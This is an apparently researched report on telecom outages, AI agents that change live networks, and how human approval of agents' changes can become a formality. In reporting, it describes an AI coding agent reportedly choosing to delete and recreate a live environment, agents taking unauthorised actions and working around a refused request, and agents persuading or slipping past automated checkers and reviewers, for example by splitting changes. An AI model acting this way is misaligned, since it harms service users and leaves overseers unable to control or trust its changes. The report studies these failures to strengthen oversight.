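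The CRTC mostly relied on supervision. In a letter signed by Wright (*Telecom*), its staff told Rogers to explain in detail any decision not to follow one of the review's recommendations. In July 2024 the regulator wrote that Rogers had addressed the cause of the outage and had confirmed carrying out all the measures (CRTC, *Telecom*, 2024). The outage reporting duties it imposed on the whole industry in 2023 would not have required anyone to test the filter change.

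### AT&T, February 2024

Early on 22 February 2024, AT&T made a change to its mobile network that contained an equipment configuration error, according to the Benton Institute's summary of the official investigation, *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings*. AT&T's wireless customers in all 50 states lost voice and 5G data service. The FCC found that the outage affected more than 125 million devices and blocked more than 92 million calls, according to Mobile World Live. More than 25,000 attempts to call 911 failed.

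AT&T was expanding its network at the time. It blamed the outage on "the application and execution of an incorrect process" in a message to users of FirstNet, AT&T's public safety network for police, firefighters and other emergency workers (Wassel, 2024, *Update on February 22 Network Outage*). According to TechRadar's *The FCC reveals what was behind the AT&T outage*, the FCC criticised AT&T for not following industry best practices, such as thoroughly testing, reviewing and approving network changes before making them.

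This is the simplest of the three failures. A test or a second engineer has a good chance of catching a wrong equipment setting, and the change process in NIST's guidance includes both. The FCC's public safety bureau thought the outage was probably preventable.

AT&T dealt with the fault itself fairly quickly but needed at least 12 hours to restore service to everyone. According to the FCC report, as quoted in Urgent Communications' *FCC report outlines cause of AT&T's February outage, impact on FirstNet*, AT&T's voice and data infrastructure was disrupted between 2:45 and 5:00 a.m. AT&T restored FirstNet first, but did not tell FirstNet customers about the outage until three hours after it began, when their service had been back for nearly an hour.

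A rollback plan that covers only the faulty setting leaves out much of the recovery. After a large mobile outage, millions of phones try to reconnect at once and can overload the network again. Rogers avoided this in 2022 by letting phones back on gradually, which it had learned to do from an earlier outage.

The FCC referred the case to its Enforcement Bureau for possible rule violations, which could have led to a fine (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, *FCC*, 2024). No general US rule required testing or approval, so the poor review was probably not a violation in itself. In November 2024, the FCC's public safety bureau reminded all operators of the industry's voluntary best practices (FCC, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers*, 2024).

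### Optus, September 2025

Optus had asked its contractor Nokia to upgrade the software on 18 firewalls, and the first 15 upgrades succeeded. The sixteenth, in South Australia, began at about 12:30 a.m. on 18 September 2025. An engineer isolated the firewall from traffic for the upgrade, but nobody had arranged another route for that traffic. The network automatically rerouted ordinary calls but not emergency calls to Triple Zero.

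During an Optus outage that lasted almost 14 hours, about three quarters of Triple Zero calls failed across South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and parts of New South Wales. 605 people tried to call, according to ChannelNews' *Optus Outsourcing Blamed For Loss of Control In Deadly Triple Zero Outage*, and more than 450 calls failed. Information Age (2026) reports that the outage was linked to two deaths.

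Optus's board commissioned an independent review from Kerry Schott, a former director of the company that runs Australia's national broadband network. The review identified ten mistakes, which Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog post on the review, lists and criticises. Several of them concern the process before the upgrade:

- Some engineers did not attend the meetings held to assess the planned work.
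- The plan did not clearly include rerouting traffic before isolating the firewall.
- Nokia chose a written procedure from 2022 that left out the rerouting.
- Three Nokia engineers reviewed the procedure, and none noticed the missing step.
- Staff classified the change as "no impact" and as urgent.
- The company's equipment database listed the firewall as low risk.

Optus also gave Nokia incorrect instructions, according to RNZ (2025). ChannelNews reports that the wrong labels let the change bypass senior review. On paper, the upgrade had a plan, a procedure, a risk rating and three reviewers.

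In the six earlier upgrades of this type of firewall, engineers had not isolated the equipment, so they had not needed to reroute traffic. This time, an engineer had doubts about the procedure and isolated the firewall as a precaution. Because traffic had not been rerouted, the isolation caused the outage.

Schott concluded that only "a lack of care about a critical service" and a lack of discipline in following procedure could explain the mistakes. Surfing Complexity disagrees, arguing that the engineers correctly followed a procedure that their colleagues had chosen and reviewed. On this view, the useful question is why the choice and the labels made sense at the time, which the review does not answer.

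The blog goes too far in claiming that none of the ten mistakes was a failure to follow the process, because missing an assessment meeting was one. But once Nokia had approved the wrong procedure, following it more carefully would not have helped. The process may also have been hard to follow. Schott told an Australian Senate inquiry about a 40-page risk management document too convoluted to put into practice, according to *Minister, when it comes to calling triple zero* by Henderson, a senator critical of the government.

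Nokia and Optus also failed to detect the problem, even though both received alerts during the upgrade. Nokia's engineers thought theirs was a false alarm caused by the work. Optus's engineers opened an incident and asked Nokia whether the upgrade explained the alert, but nobody investigated further. The engineers who checked the firewall afterwards missed the rising rate of failed calls. Optus monitored Triple Zero calls only as a national total, which hid a failure confined to some regions.

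Optus notified the government at 2:45 p.m. Seven minutes later, it added that it had fixed the problem and that up to 10 calls might have failed, according to the *Opening Statement* from DITRDCSA, the department responsible for communications. The department learned the full extent of the problem the following afternoon.

Australia's regulator has been tougher on Optus than its counterparts were on Rogers or AT&T. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) used new legal powers to issue Optus a formal direction about its emergency call service (ACMA, *Action on telco consumer protections*, 2026). In July 2026 it took Optus to the Federal Court, alleging 1,005 breaches of the duties to give callers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls to it. According to ACMA (2026), the court can impose up to A$250,000 for each breach, or about A$251 million in total. Optus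 had already paid more than A$12 million in penalties over an outage in November 2023.

Optus says it accepts full accountability for the outage, and it promised to carry out all 21 of Schott's recommendations. The court case concerns the calls that did not connect, so a better-documented upgrade that blocked the same calls would have broken the same duties.

### Which of these failures could an agent reduce?

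The three outages involved four kinds of failure, and an AI agent would probably affect each one differently.

| Failure | Where it occurred | Likely effect of using an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Risk rating too low | Rogers, Optus | Worse, if the agent bases ratings on past success |
| Inadequate testing or review | AT&T, Rogers | Better, if the process requires the check |
| Completed review that missed the fault | Rogers, Optus | Depends on what the agent compares |
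| Slow detection or diagnosis | Rogers, Optus | Better, if the agent has the right data and a working connection |

Agents could plausibly reduce skipped steps, because software does not get tired during overnight maintenance and an agent could run the same tests before and after every change. An agent may still leave out a step, so it would be more dependable to have an ordinary program block each change until every test required by its risk rating has a result. Neither an agent nor such a program would have prevented the Rogers outage. The change's low risk rating had removed the requirement for a laboratory test, so an agent that followed the process perfectly would have deleted the filter without one.

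The faulty Optus procedure shows that what a review catches depends on what the reviewer checks. An agent could have compared the procedure with the records of the six earlier upgrades and pointed out that none of them had isolated the firewall. Language models are well suited to such comparisons, which people find tedious. But if Optus had only asked an agent to confirm that the engineers were following the approved procedure, the agent could have correctly said they were without finding the fault.

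Like the engineer, an agent that plans its own steps might add a precaution that is sensible in most situations but harmful in the current one. A person reading the agent's log might even find the extra step reassuring.

Faster detection is probably the most promising use of an AI agent here. The 605 attempted calls averaged about 43 an hour, of which roughly 32 failed. Even with fewer calls at night, an agent watching each region would probably have seen enough failures to raise an alarm within the first few hours. Given only the national total, it could have missed the problem as people did. Like them, it would also have had to tell real alarms from the harmless ones that upgrades set off, and after seeing many harmless alarms it might dismiss the next one. Optus could have fixed much of this without AI by setting an ordinary alarm on the failure rate in each region.

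The crash at Rogers cut off remote engineers, and it would have cut off an agent running outside the network too. Rogers also struggled to find the cause because it had made several changes in one night. An agent that made dozens would leave more possible causes to investigate, unless it made them one at a time and checked the network after each.

### Ratings that fall with past success

Rogers's algorithm had some logic behind it, but five successes prove little. A team that has completed five phases of an upgrade has shown some competence, and most organisations trust a familiar procedure more than a new one. ITIL's standard changes rest on the same idea. But if each phase had a 13% chance of failing, all five would still succeed about half the time. The same is true of the 15 successful firewall upgrades at Optus if each had a 4.5% chance of failing.

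Those calculations also assume that the changes are alike, but the changes at Rogers were not. Nobody could tell from the success of earlier phases what would happen when somebody deleted the filter in the sixth. At Optus, the sixteenth upgrade had the same name as earlier ones, but it was a different change because it involved isolating the firewall.

A risk rating normally combines the chance of failure with the damage a failure would do. Past success provides evidence about the chance of failure but almost none about the damage. Rogers's core routers carried all of its traffic in the sixth phase, as they had in the first, so a mistake there could still take down the whole network.

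Lowering the rating after earlier successes can also remove the scrutiny that produced them. Rogers's first phases had higher ratings, which called for more scrutiny, and that may have helped them succeed. The algorithm then lowered the rating because those phases had succeeded, which reduced the scrutiny required. An operator that relaxes its checks this way will not find out how much they helped until a change fails.

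Agents could make the problem much worse because they build up a record quickly. An agent that makes 50 changes a day reaches 1,000 in 20 days. Suppose one in every 1,000 of its changes causes a serious outage, or one outage every 20 days on average. The agent would still have more than a one in three chance of completing its first 1,000 changes without a serious outage, and the operator might then relax its checks because of that perfect record.

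The same thing could happen without a formula if a utility asked an agent to rate each new change by searching the utility's records for similar ones. For the sixteenth firewall, the agent would have found 15 successes and a database entry describing the equipment as low risk, and it could have produced a well-argued low rating from them. If the same agent also wrote the changes, its past work would be the main reason for not examining its next change.

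A change can also look successful until it contributes to an outage. Optus had earlier cut a timer from 600 seconds to 10 so that certain phones would retry faster after a failed call. The timer controls how long a phone keeps trying to connect an emergency call. Schott's review found that this setting was the only significant difference between how Optus's network and other Australian networks handled Triple Zero calls, and Surfing Complexity counts it as a contributor to the outage. Optus has since put the timer back to 600 seconds. Until September 2025, a rating system that learned from closed tickets could have counted the shorter timer as a success.

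Operators can let past success lower a change's risk rating but set a minimum based on the damage the change could do. A core routing filter would then need a laboratory test however many earlier phases had succeeded. Rogers's restricted class appears to work in roughly this way. The company's new method also lets laboratory testing lower a change's rating. A laboratory result is better evidence than the success of earlier phases because it comes from the change itself, but Xona Partners warn that a test is only useful if it reproduces the live network closely enough.

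## Where do AI agents already change live systems, and what has gone wrong?

By late 2026, AI agents were changing settings on a few live telecom networks without a person confirming each change. The tasks were narrow, such as adjusting mobile sites near a Christmas market. On power grids, the known projects use language models to advise operators or sort through outage reports. The best-known outage linked to an agent happened at Amazon's cloud business, and Amazon denies that the agent caused it.

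### How the telecom industry measures autonomy

TM Forum, an association of telecom operators and their suppliers, rates the autonomy of networks from Level 0 to Level 5, on a scale modelled on the one for self-driving cars. People run a Level 0 network by hand, with some help monitoring it, while a Level 5 network runs itself in every situation. The rating depends on whether people or the network do each of five jobs: noticing what is happening, working out why, deciding what to do, doing it, and setting the goal (Telecoms Tech News, 2026).

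For change management, the biggest step is from Level 3 to Level 4. At Level 3, machines help people decide but still rely on human oversight, according to the equipment maker Nokia's summary of the scale. At Level 4, software does the first four jobs itself, and people only help set the goal. An engineer might set a target for connection speed, and the software would choose and make the changes needed to meet it. Nobody would approve the individual changes, so Level 4 depends on some form of standing authorisation.

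TM Forum assigns a level to each "scenario", which is one type of work in one part of the network, such as handling faults in the radio network. An operator that announces Level 4 may therefore have reached it in only one scenario and still be at Level 2 in the rest.

By June 2026, TM Forum had awarded 40 validations to 17 operators, but it placed most operators between Levels 2 and 3 overall. In its survey, 21% of respondents put their company at Level 3 or above, up from 19% a year earlier, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* (2026). The survey had 125 respondents, so two percentage points equal two or three people.

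A study by Accenture, a consultancy, found much less autonomy than TM Forum estimated, with 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1. Part of the difference may come from how autonomy was measured, since TM Forum found its own evaluation tool too subjective and is improving it. TM Forum also reports that 81% of operators are aiming for Level 4 or above by 2030, while only 22% in Accenture's study expected to reach that level by then.

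### Agents on live telecom networks

Deutsche Telekom has described its agent in more detail than most operators have. The RAN Guardian Agent, built on Google's Gemini models, went live in Germany in November 2025. It manages the radio access network (RAN), the masts and antennas that phones connect to, when large events draw crowds. *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience* (Geelen, 2026), a company announcement, reports that the agent triggered over 100 corrective actions at Christmas markets in its first month.

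Geelen says in the launch announcement that the system consists of several agents. One searches online directories and social media for upcoming events and estimates their size. Another checks whether nearby antennas can handle the crowd, monitors them during the event and recommends measures. A third carries out the measures, for example by reallocating capacity or adjusting the configuration, and records what it did.

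During the February 2026 carnival season, the system checked 611 mobile sites for about 130 events. Only five sites reached peak load, and the agent adjusted those, so most of its work was monitoring.

Deutsche Telekom does not have a person confirm most of these actions. Ahmed Hafez, who leads its network strategy, said the company was happy to let agents make most decisions, according to TelecomTV's *Deutsche Telekom outlines rapid progress towards being AI native* (2025). The company reduces the risk by giving an agent a finite list of actions, all considered safe. People monitor the results and can stop the agent at any time.

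This is close to the arrangement that would be easiest to defend under the grid rules. The list also limits the harm from false information, which matters because the agent relies on public websites. If someone advertised a fake festival and the agent's checks missed it, the agent might prepare the wrong masts for a crowd, but it could only take actions on the list. The list gives less protection when an action that is safe at one site causes trouble at fifty sites at once.

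Deutsche Telekom is more cautious outside the radio network. It plans to keep human approval for critical changes as it extends agents there, according to Tomás (2026), in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation*. A bad setting in the core can affect the whole country, as it did at Rogers, rather than just the people near one mast. As with ITIL's categories, much depends on who decides that a change is critical.

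NBN Co, which runs Australia's national broadband network, uses an agent to manage weather-related slowdowns on its fixed wireless connections, which bring broadband to homes by radio. The slowdowns happen when the atmosphere bends the radio signals. The agent predicts a slowdown, finds the cause, and makes the fix, according to TelcoNews Australia. It can also roll back its changes. Ericsson (2026), which supplies the system, announced that TM Forum validated it at Level 4 for this one job in June 2026, on a network that covers 800,000 homes and businesses.

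No person confirms the agent's fixes in what Ericsson calls the standard operational flow, but an operator decides what counts as standard. Telecoms Tech News suggests asking how often non-standard cases occur and who is on duty when they do. It also cites research by the firm TeckNexus, which tracks 50 operators and found that none had removed the human reviewer from exception handling.

That finding is only partly reassuring, because a reviewer of exceptions sees only the cases that the software flags as unusual. If the agent misdiagnoses a fault and confidently applies the wrong fix, the case may look standard and never reach the reviewer. Operators can catch some of these mistakes by also having people check a random sample of ordinary cases.

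In the United States, T-Mobile made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during a winter storm in January 2026 to keep customers connected, its chief technology officer told an industry conference. Fierce Network's report of the talk does not specify whether anyone approved them. Reviewing them all at one minute each would have taken 500 hours, so people probably did not approve each one individually. It is also unclear how many of the adjustments were made by agents. Operators have long used ordinary software to adjust antennas, and T-Mobile described a network full of cooperating agents as its vision for the future.

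Telstra, Australia's largest telecom company, uses automation to detect faults and recover from them faster, but keeps people involved in the most important decisions, according to Fierce Network's *Telstra says network automation is something telcos 'have to earn'*. The executive interviewed expected to always have a human in the loop for policy and complex exceptions.

### Announcements and working systems

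Telecom companies often announce agents well before using them. In early 2026, Deutsche Telekom presented a second system, MINDR, meant to diagnose and repair problems across the whole network, with its first production releases planned for later that year. In June 2026, Nokia and Google Cloud announced six agents for Nokia's fault-handling software, with engineers approving the agents' actions, according to TeckNexus' *Nokia and Google Cloud Put AI Agents Inside Network Operations* (2026). This is a product for sale, and operators that buy it may use it differently.

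| System | What it does | Does a person confirm each action? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Telekom, RAN Guardian | Adjusts mobile sites near large events | Not for most actions | Company's account of live use |
| NBN Co | Corrects wireless slowdowns caused by weather | Not in the standard flow | TM Forum validation and supplier's account |
| T-Mobile | Adjusted antennas during a storm | Unclear, but unlikely | Executive's talk |
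| Deutsche Telekom, wider network | Extends agents beyond the radio network | Yes, for critical changes | Company's plans |
| Nokia and Google Cloud | Helps engineers resolve faults | Yes | Product announcement |

Sellers also tend to claim larger benefits than operators do. Nokia and Google Cloud promise to cut the time to resolve faults by 50–80%. China Mobile, which uses Level 4 systems in its operations centres, reports an average cut of 30%. The Indonesian operator Telkomsel measured a 6% cut in a regional trial of AI that predicts network problems. These figures come from different systems on different networks, so they aren't directly comparable, but an operator should be wary of planning around the highest one.

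Even Deutsche Telekom's own figures for the time saved vary. At launch, the company said that work that had taken roughly an hour now took a few minutes. In 2026, it said the time had fallen from hours to around a minute. Neither announcement gives the number of agent actions that were wrong or had to be reversed, which is the figure an approver would most want.

According to *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026), agents across the industry mostly analyse data, find faults and recommend actions. Letting them carry out decisions without people is still a longer-term ambition for most operators. RAN Guardian and NBN Co's system are therefore ahead of common practice, though their mistakes should affect only a limited area and be easy to reverse.

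### Power grids

Grid projects have kept language models further from the controls. In 2024, researchers at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) described a research design for eGridGPT, a control room assistant. The model would interpret what is happening on the grid and suggest actions, a simulation would test them, and the human operator would decide.

Outage planning is another early use. Owners of power plants and lines regularly take equipment out of service for maintenance, and the grid operator has to make sure the remaining equipment can carry the load. In July 2025, California's grid operator and the software company OATI announced a pilot of Genie, a generative AI tool, to help analyse outage reports that engineers had been reading themselves.

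A tool like this can affect the grid without access to any equipment. Suppose two lines feed the same city, and the tool misreads the dates in one maintenance report. An engineer who relies on its summary could approve both outages for the same morning. The approval would be formally valid, but the engineer might have caught the clash by reading the original reports. A simple program that compares the dates in the structured request forms would be a useful second check, because it does not depend on the tool's reading of the text.

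Neither project involves an agent that opens breakers by itself. FERC's auditors found general-purpose AI tools in protected grid environments in 2026, but using a chat assistant to summarise documents there is very different from letting one switch a line.

### Amazon's December 2025 outage

In mid-December 2025, a service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, stopped working for 13 hours after engineers allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make certain changes. Four people familiar with the matter gave this account in the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, and said Kiro had decided that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment".

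Deleting and rebuilding a system is common in cloud computing, and is often the quickest way to fix a fault on a test copy. But when the system is live, customers lose the service until the rebuild is finished.

Amazon employees told the newspaper that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them, with the same permissions. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval, as they normally would. One senior employee called this outage and an earlier disruption "small but entirely foreseeable". Three employees linked the earlier disruption to another Amazon tool, Q Developer.

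Amazon published a rebuttal blaming user error. It said the engineer was working under a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. According to Amazon, the outage affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action, and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

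Amazon's statements about the earlier disruption are harder to follow. The company first told the newspaper that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", which suggests that something had happened. In its rebuttal, Amazon then said it was entirely false that a second event had affected AWS. Both statements could be true if the event was internal or happened in another part of Amazon.

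Many outlets covered the dispute, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, has an entry for it. But the coverage listed there is based largely on the Financial Times' anonymous sources and Amazon's reply, so the additional articles add little evidence.

### What would settle the dispute

Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved, and nothing in the employees' account contradicts the claim that the engineer's permissions were too broad. Amazon and the employees disagree about which of these facts to call the cause.

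Broad permissions allowed Kiro to delete the environment, but they don't explain why it did. An engineer with the same permissions might have looked for a smaller repair first. But engineers have also deleted live systems by mistake, and a sensible access policy would have stopped both Kiro and an engineer.

Amazon's explanation also leaves a gap. Permissions determine what a tool is able to do, while the authorisation prompt determines whether it asks first. If Kiro asked, the engineer approved the deletion, perhaps without reading the request closely. If it did not ask, somebody had changed the default or the prompt had failed. Several kinds of evidence would help to decide between the accounts:

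- Kiro's log of the session, including the engineer's instructions, the proposed deletion and any approval
- the access rules in force that day, and whether an engineer making the same change by hand would have needed a second person
- repeated trials on a copy of the system, comparing how often Kiro and experienced engineers choose deletion
- the rate of incidents per change at Amazon, with and without AI tools

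The log would show whether a person knowingly accepted the deletion. If so, Amazon's term "user error" would be fair, although the agent's bad proposal would still be part of the cause. The trials would test Amazon's claim that AI involvement was a coincidence. That claim would be hard to maintain if Kiro chose deletion in 30 of 100 runs and engineers almost never did. Amazon has said it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more frequent with AI tools, but this is hard to assess without the error rates. Amazon's internal review of the outage probably has answers to some of these questions.

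On either account, the change process failed because it let one engineer allow a destructive change to a live system without independent approval. Separation of duties would have given a second person the chance to object, whether an engineer or an agent proposed the change.

Afterwards, Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" and staff training. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. The wording also leaves unclear whether peers must review each change or only the access. If they review only access, a colleague could properly approve an engineer's access to the live system for the afternoon, and the engineer's agent could then delete the system.

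### Amazon's retail outages in March 2026

Amazon's shopping website and app failed for nearly six hours in early March 2026, leaving customers unable to complete purchases. Amazon said the cause was an erroneous software deployment. The outage was one of four high-severity incidents in a single week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026).

The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* describes a briefing note for an internal meeting that cited a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The note also said that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. The newspaper later reported that the reference to generative AI had been removed before the meeting. According to documents obtained by CNBC, a senior vice-president also planned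 to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of Amazon's shop.

Amazon disputes much of this. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that it introduced no new approval requirements. The last claim conflicts with the reported note unless the note restated an existing rule. Checking Amazon's deployment system could settle the question. If the system began in March to block AI-assisted changes that lacked a senior engineer's approval, the requirement was new in practice.

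In the one incident that Amazon connects with AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blames its systems for letting the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have. The agent only gave advice, but having a person make the change did not prevent the outage. Optus had a similar failure when engineers followed an old procedure that left out a necessary step. An agent that reads a company's documents will pass on their errors, possibly in a more convincing form than the original page. A utility that wants to use an agent to plan changes should first find out which of its procedures are out of date.

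### Regulated services

Amazon's outages did not involve a power grid or a public telephone network. Deutsche Telekom's announcements about RAN Guardian mention no outage caused by the agent, but companies rarely report failures in product announcements. None of the publicly documented cases here involves an agent's change disrupting a regulated power or telecom service in 2026, but that does not show that no such disruption happened.

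Agents' past behavior gives reason to expect some failures. In some security tests in 2026, agents took actions they weren't authorized to take, and Pearce mentions an AI system that accessed an Australian government portal after its initial request was denied. An agent that works around a refusal would be a serious problem in change management, where the change board's refusal is supposed to be final.

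Existing reporting rules might not reveal an AI agent's part in an outage. The FCC, for example, treats operators' outage reports as confidential by default. An operator could also accurately describe the cause as a configuration error without saying whether a person or an agent had entered the configuration. Regulators could learn more by asking in every outage report whether an agent had proposed, approved or carried out the change, and whether a person had examined it first.

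## When does human approval of an agent's changes become a formality?

Approval becomes a formality when the approver would sign off a faulty change as readily as a sound one. An approver who has only a minute to review a firewall rule, or who reads only the agent's description of it, isn't being dishonest by approving it, but the approval is no longer evidence that the rule is safe.

Human approval can become a formality in at least seven ways. In each case the paperwork is in order, so an auditor would have to look beyond it to find the problem.

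| How approval loses its function | What an auditor would see | What the record would fail to show |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers get more changes than they can read | An authorised person's approval of every change | How long the approver spent on it, or whether they opened it |
| The agent summarises its own change | A clear description, a risk analysis and an approval | Whether the approver compared the description with the actual commands |
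| A standing authorisation outgrows its scope | A valid authorisation and a log of the changes made under it | Whether the people who signed it had such changes in mind |
| Someone splits a large change into small ones | Several changes, each correctly rated as low risk | That together they amount to a high-risk change |
| The agent works under an employee's account | A change by one employee and an approval by another | Whether either employee saw the change |
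| One model writes and reviews | Two accounts and a passed review | Whether the reviewer could have caught the writer's mistakes |
| Staff use the emergency route routinely | An emergency ticket, approved afterwards | Whether there was an emergency |

### More changes than approvers can read

Suppose a utility's approvers have a combined 480 minutes a day to review changes. With 40 changes a day, they can spend 12 minutes on each. If agents raise the number to 400, they can spend only 1.2 minutes on each. Suppose also that 2% of changes are faulty, and that approvers catch 60% of the faults when they have 12 minutes per change but only 10% when they have 1.2.

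| | 40 changes a day | 400 changes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per change | 12 | 1.2 |
| Faulty changes | 0.8 | 8 |
| Share of faults caught (assumed) | 60% | 10% |
| Faults caught | 0.48 | 0.8 |
| Faults missed | 0.32 | 7.2 |

The approvers used to miss one fault about every three days, and now they miss seven a day. For misses to return to the old rate at the new volume, the agent's fault rate would have to fall by a factor of about 22, from 2% to about 0.09%. With 400 changes a day and 90% of faults missed, that would leave roughly 0.32 missed faults a day.

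The detection rates are assumptions, and another utility's could be very different. But much of the increase in missed faults comes from having ten times as many changes to review. If the approvers still caught 60% of faults in 1.2-minute reviews, they would miss 3.2 a day, ten times as many as before.

A manager might not notice the decline. In the example, approvers catch 0.8 faults a day, up from 0.48, so a chart of rejected changes would make it look as if review had become more useful.

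Approvers could also spend more time on the riskiest changes, such as nine minutes on each of the top 40 and 20 seconds on each of the others. If those 40 contained half the faults, and approvers caught 60% of the faults in them and none in the other changes, they would miss 5.6 faults a day. That is better than 7.2, but it depends on a risk rating that identifies the right 40 changes. Rogers's rating did not identify the change that took down its network.

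Asking people to approve more actions can make the outcome worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request. A reviewer who gets five requests reads them all carefully, but one who has already approved 300 routine actions also approves the malicious one that follows. This result comes from a model, not from observing real reviewers. An operator could test its own approvers by planting known faults among the changes and counting how many they catch, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests.

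There is data on what happens when changes increase faster than reviewers, though it comes from a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they go in) per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times.

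The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without commenting.

A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it and found nothing to fix. The company also did not reverse a larger share of its changes than before, though He and colleagues caution that this measure misses incidents and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. Reviewers wrote about 9% more comments on pull requests labelled as AI-made than on others of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer over them. Review most likely became thinner because the company ran short of reviewers, not because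 the reviewers stopped caring.

### What the approver reads

Suppose the utility's agent opens the vendor's port to 256 addresses instead of one, and summarises the change as "allows the vendor's monitoring server to connect". The summary is true, but an approver who reads nothing else approves the rule knowing its purpose and not that it admits 255 extra addresses.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but important errors when the screen listed the agent's steps with summaries in between. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully improve their final accuracy. A better-written summary could therefore make an approver more confident without improving the reliability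 of the approval.

Approval can become a formality even when the approver sees the raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. In 80 of the reports, users had switched on automatic approval.

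The AI company Anthropic thinks an agent's explanations can mislead whoever reviews its work. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks the actions of Claude Code, its coding agent. The engineers hide the agent's messages from the classifier so that the agent "can't talk the classifier into making a bad call". They also found that the classifier did worse on their tests when it could read those messages and the results of the agent's actions. A change board usually gets the agent's account of its change, and often little else.

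AI-written reviews can also direct people's attention. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers who used such reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

### Permission that grows

A standing authorisation can come to cover more than it was meant to, even if nobody edits it. Suppose a utility authorises its agent to manage vendor connections when it has three vendors, all of which only read measurements. A year later the utility has thirty vendors, and one of them can send commands to equipment. The signed record still covers everything the agent does, because the agent is still managing vendor connections. The grid rule on authorising systems to automate changes makes records like this more likely.

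By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let it run some commands without asking, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic adds that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed whole scripting languages, which is nearly as permissive because a script can contain almost any command. A user who only wanted the agent to run Python tests without interruptions may also have allowed it to delete files.

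An automated approver can also interpret a permission too broadly. When Anthropic tested its checker on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, the checker let 17% through. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the checker had identified the danger but treated an earlier instruction or approval as consent to a broader action.

Splitting a change into steps exploits the same weakness, because each step stays within the rules. On Monday, an agent creates a group of addresses on the firewall that contains one test server. On Tuesday, it lets the vendor connect to the group, which is low risk because the test server controls nothing. On Wednesday, it adds two control servers to the group, which looks like an edit to a list. The vendor can now reach the control system, although no single request described that access. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive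 anyone, because agents normally break tasks into steps.

There is little evidence on how often people or agents split changes to avoid review. He et al. checked whether developers had split their work to meet their company's target for the number of changes, and found that the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. They did not check for splitting to avoid review.

Routine use of the emergency route leaves more evidence because an auditor can count the tickets, but the count alone can mislead. Simmons & Simmons report that the FCA's review of British financial firms linked heavy reliance on old technology with more emergency changes. A utility with ageing equipment might have many real emergencies, while another might file its agent's ordinary repairs as emergencies, so the auditor would need the reason for each ticket.

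### Two names and no reader

Suppose an engineer's agent writes a firewall rule from the engineer's account, and a colleague's agent approves it from the colleague's account. The log shows one person proposing the rule and another approving it, as separation of duties requires, but it's possible that neither person knew about the rule.

Even researchers who look for agents' work have trouble separating it from people's. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) had to remove 1,044 pull requests from a large collection taken from the code-sharing site GitHub, because they were labeled as human but automated agents had created them. The researchers found these through account names and mentions of AI tools in the text, then checked them by hand. This method can't detect an agent that works under a person's ordinary account and leaves no such mention,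 so the true number may be higher.

They also found that, of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents, 61% had no review, and AI agents were the only reviewers for 59% of the rest. The writer and the reviewer did not necessarily use the same model, but if they did, they could share a misunderstanding. An auditor might not be able to tell, because a log may list the two accounts but not the models behind them.

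### How often people accept an agent's requests

Claude Code users accepted 93% of its permission prompts according to Anthropic's earlier article, and 97% according to its August 2026 article. A high acceptance rate is little evidence by itself that approval has become a formality, because a perfectly careful reviewer would accept 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The same users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they were willing to refuse some requests. They may have rejected plans more often because a plan is easier to judge than an isolated command, or because they had stronger preferences about plans.

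A better test is whether people refuse a request they should refuse. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

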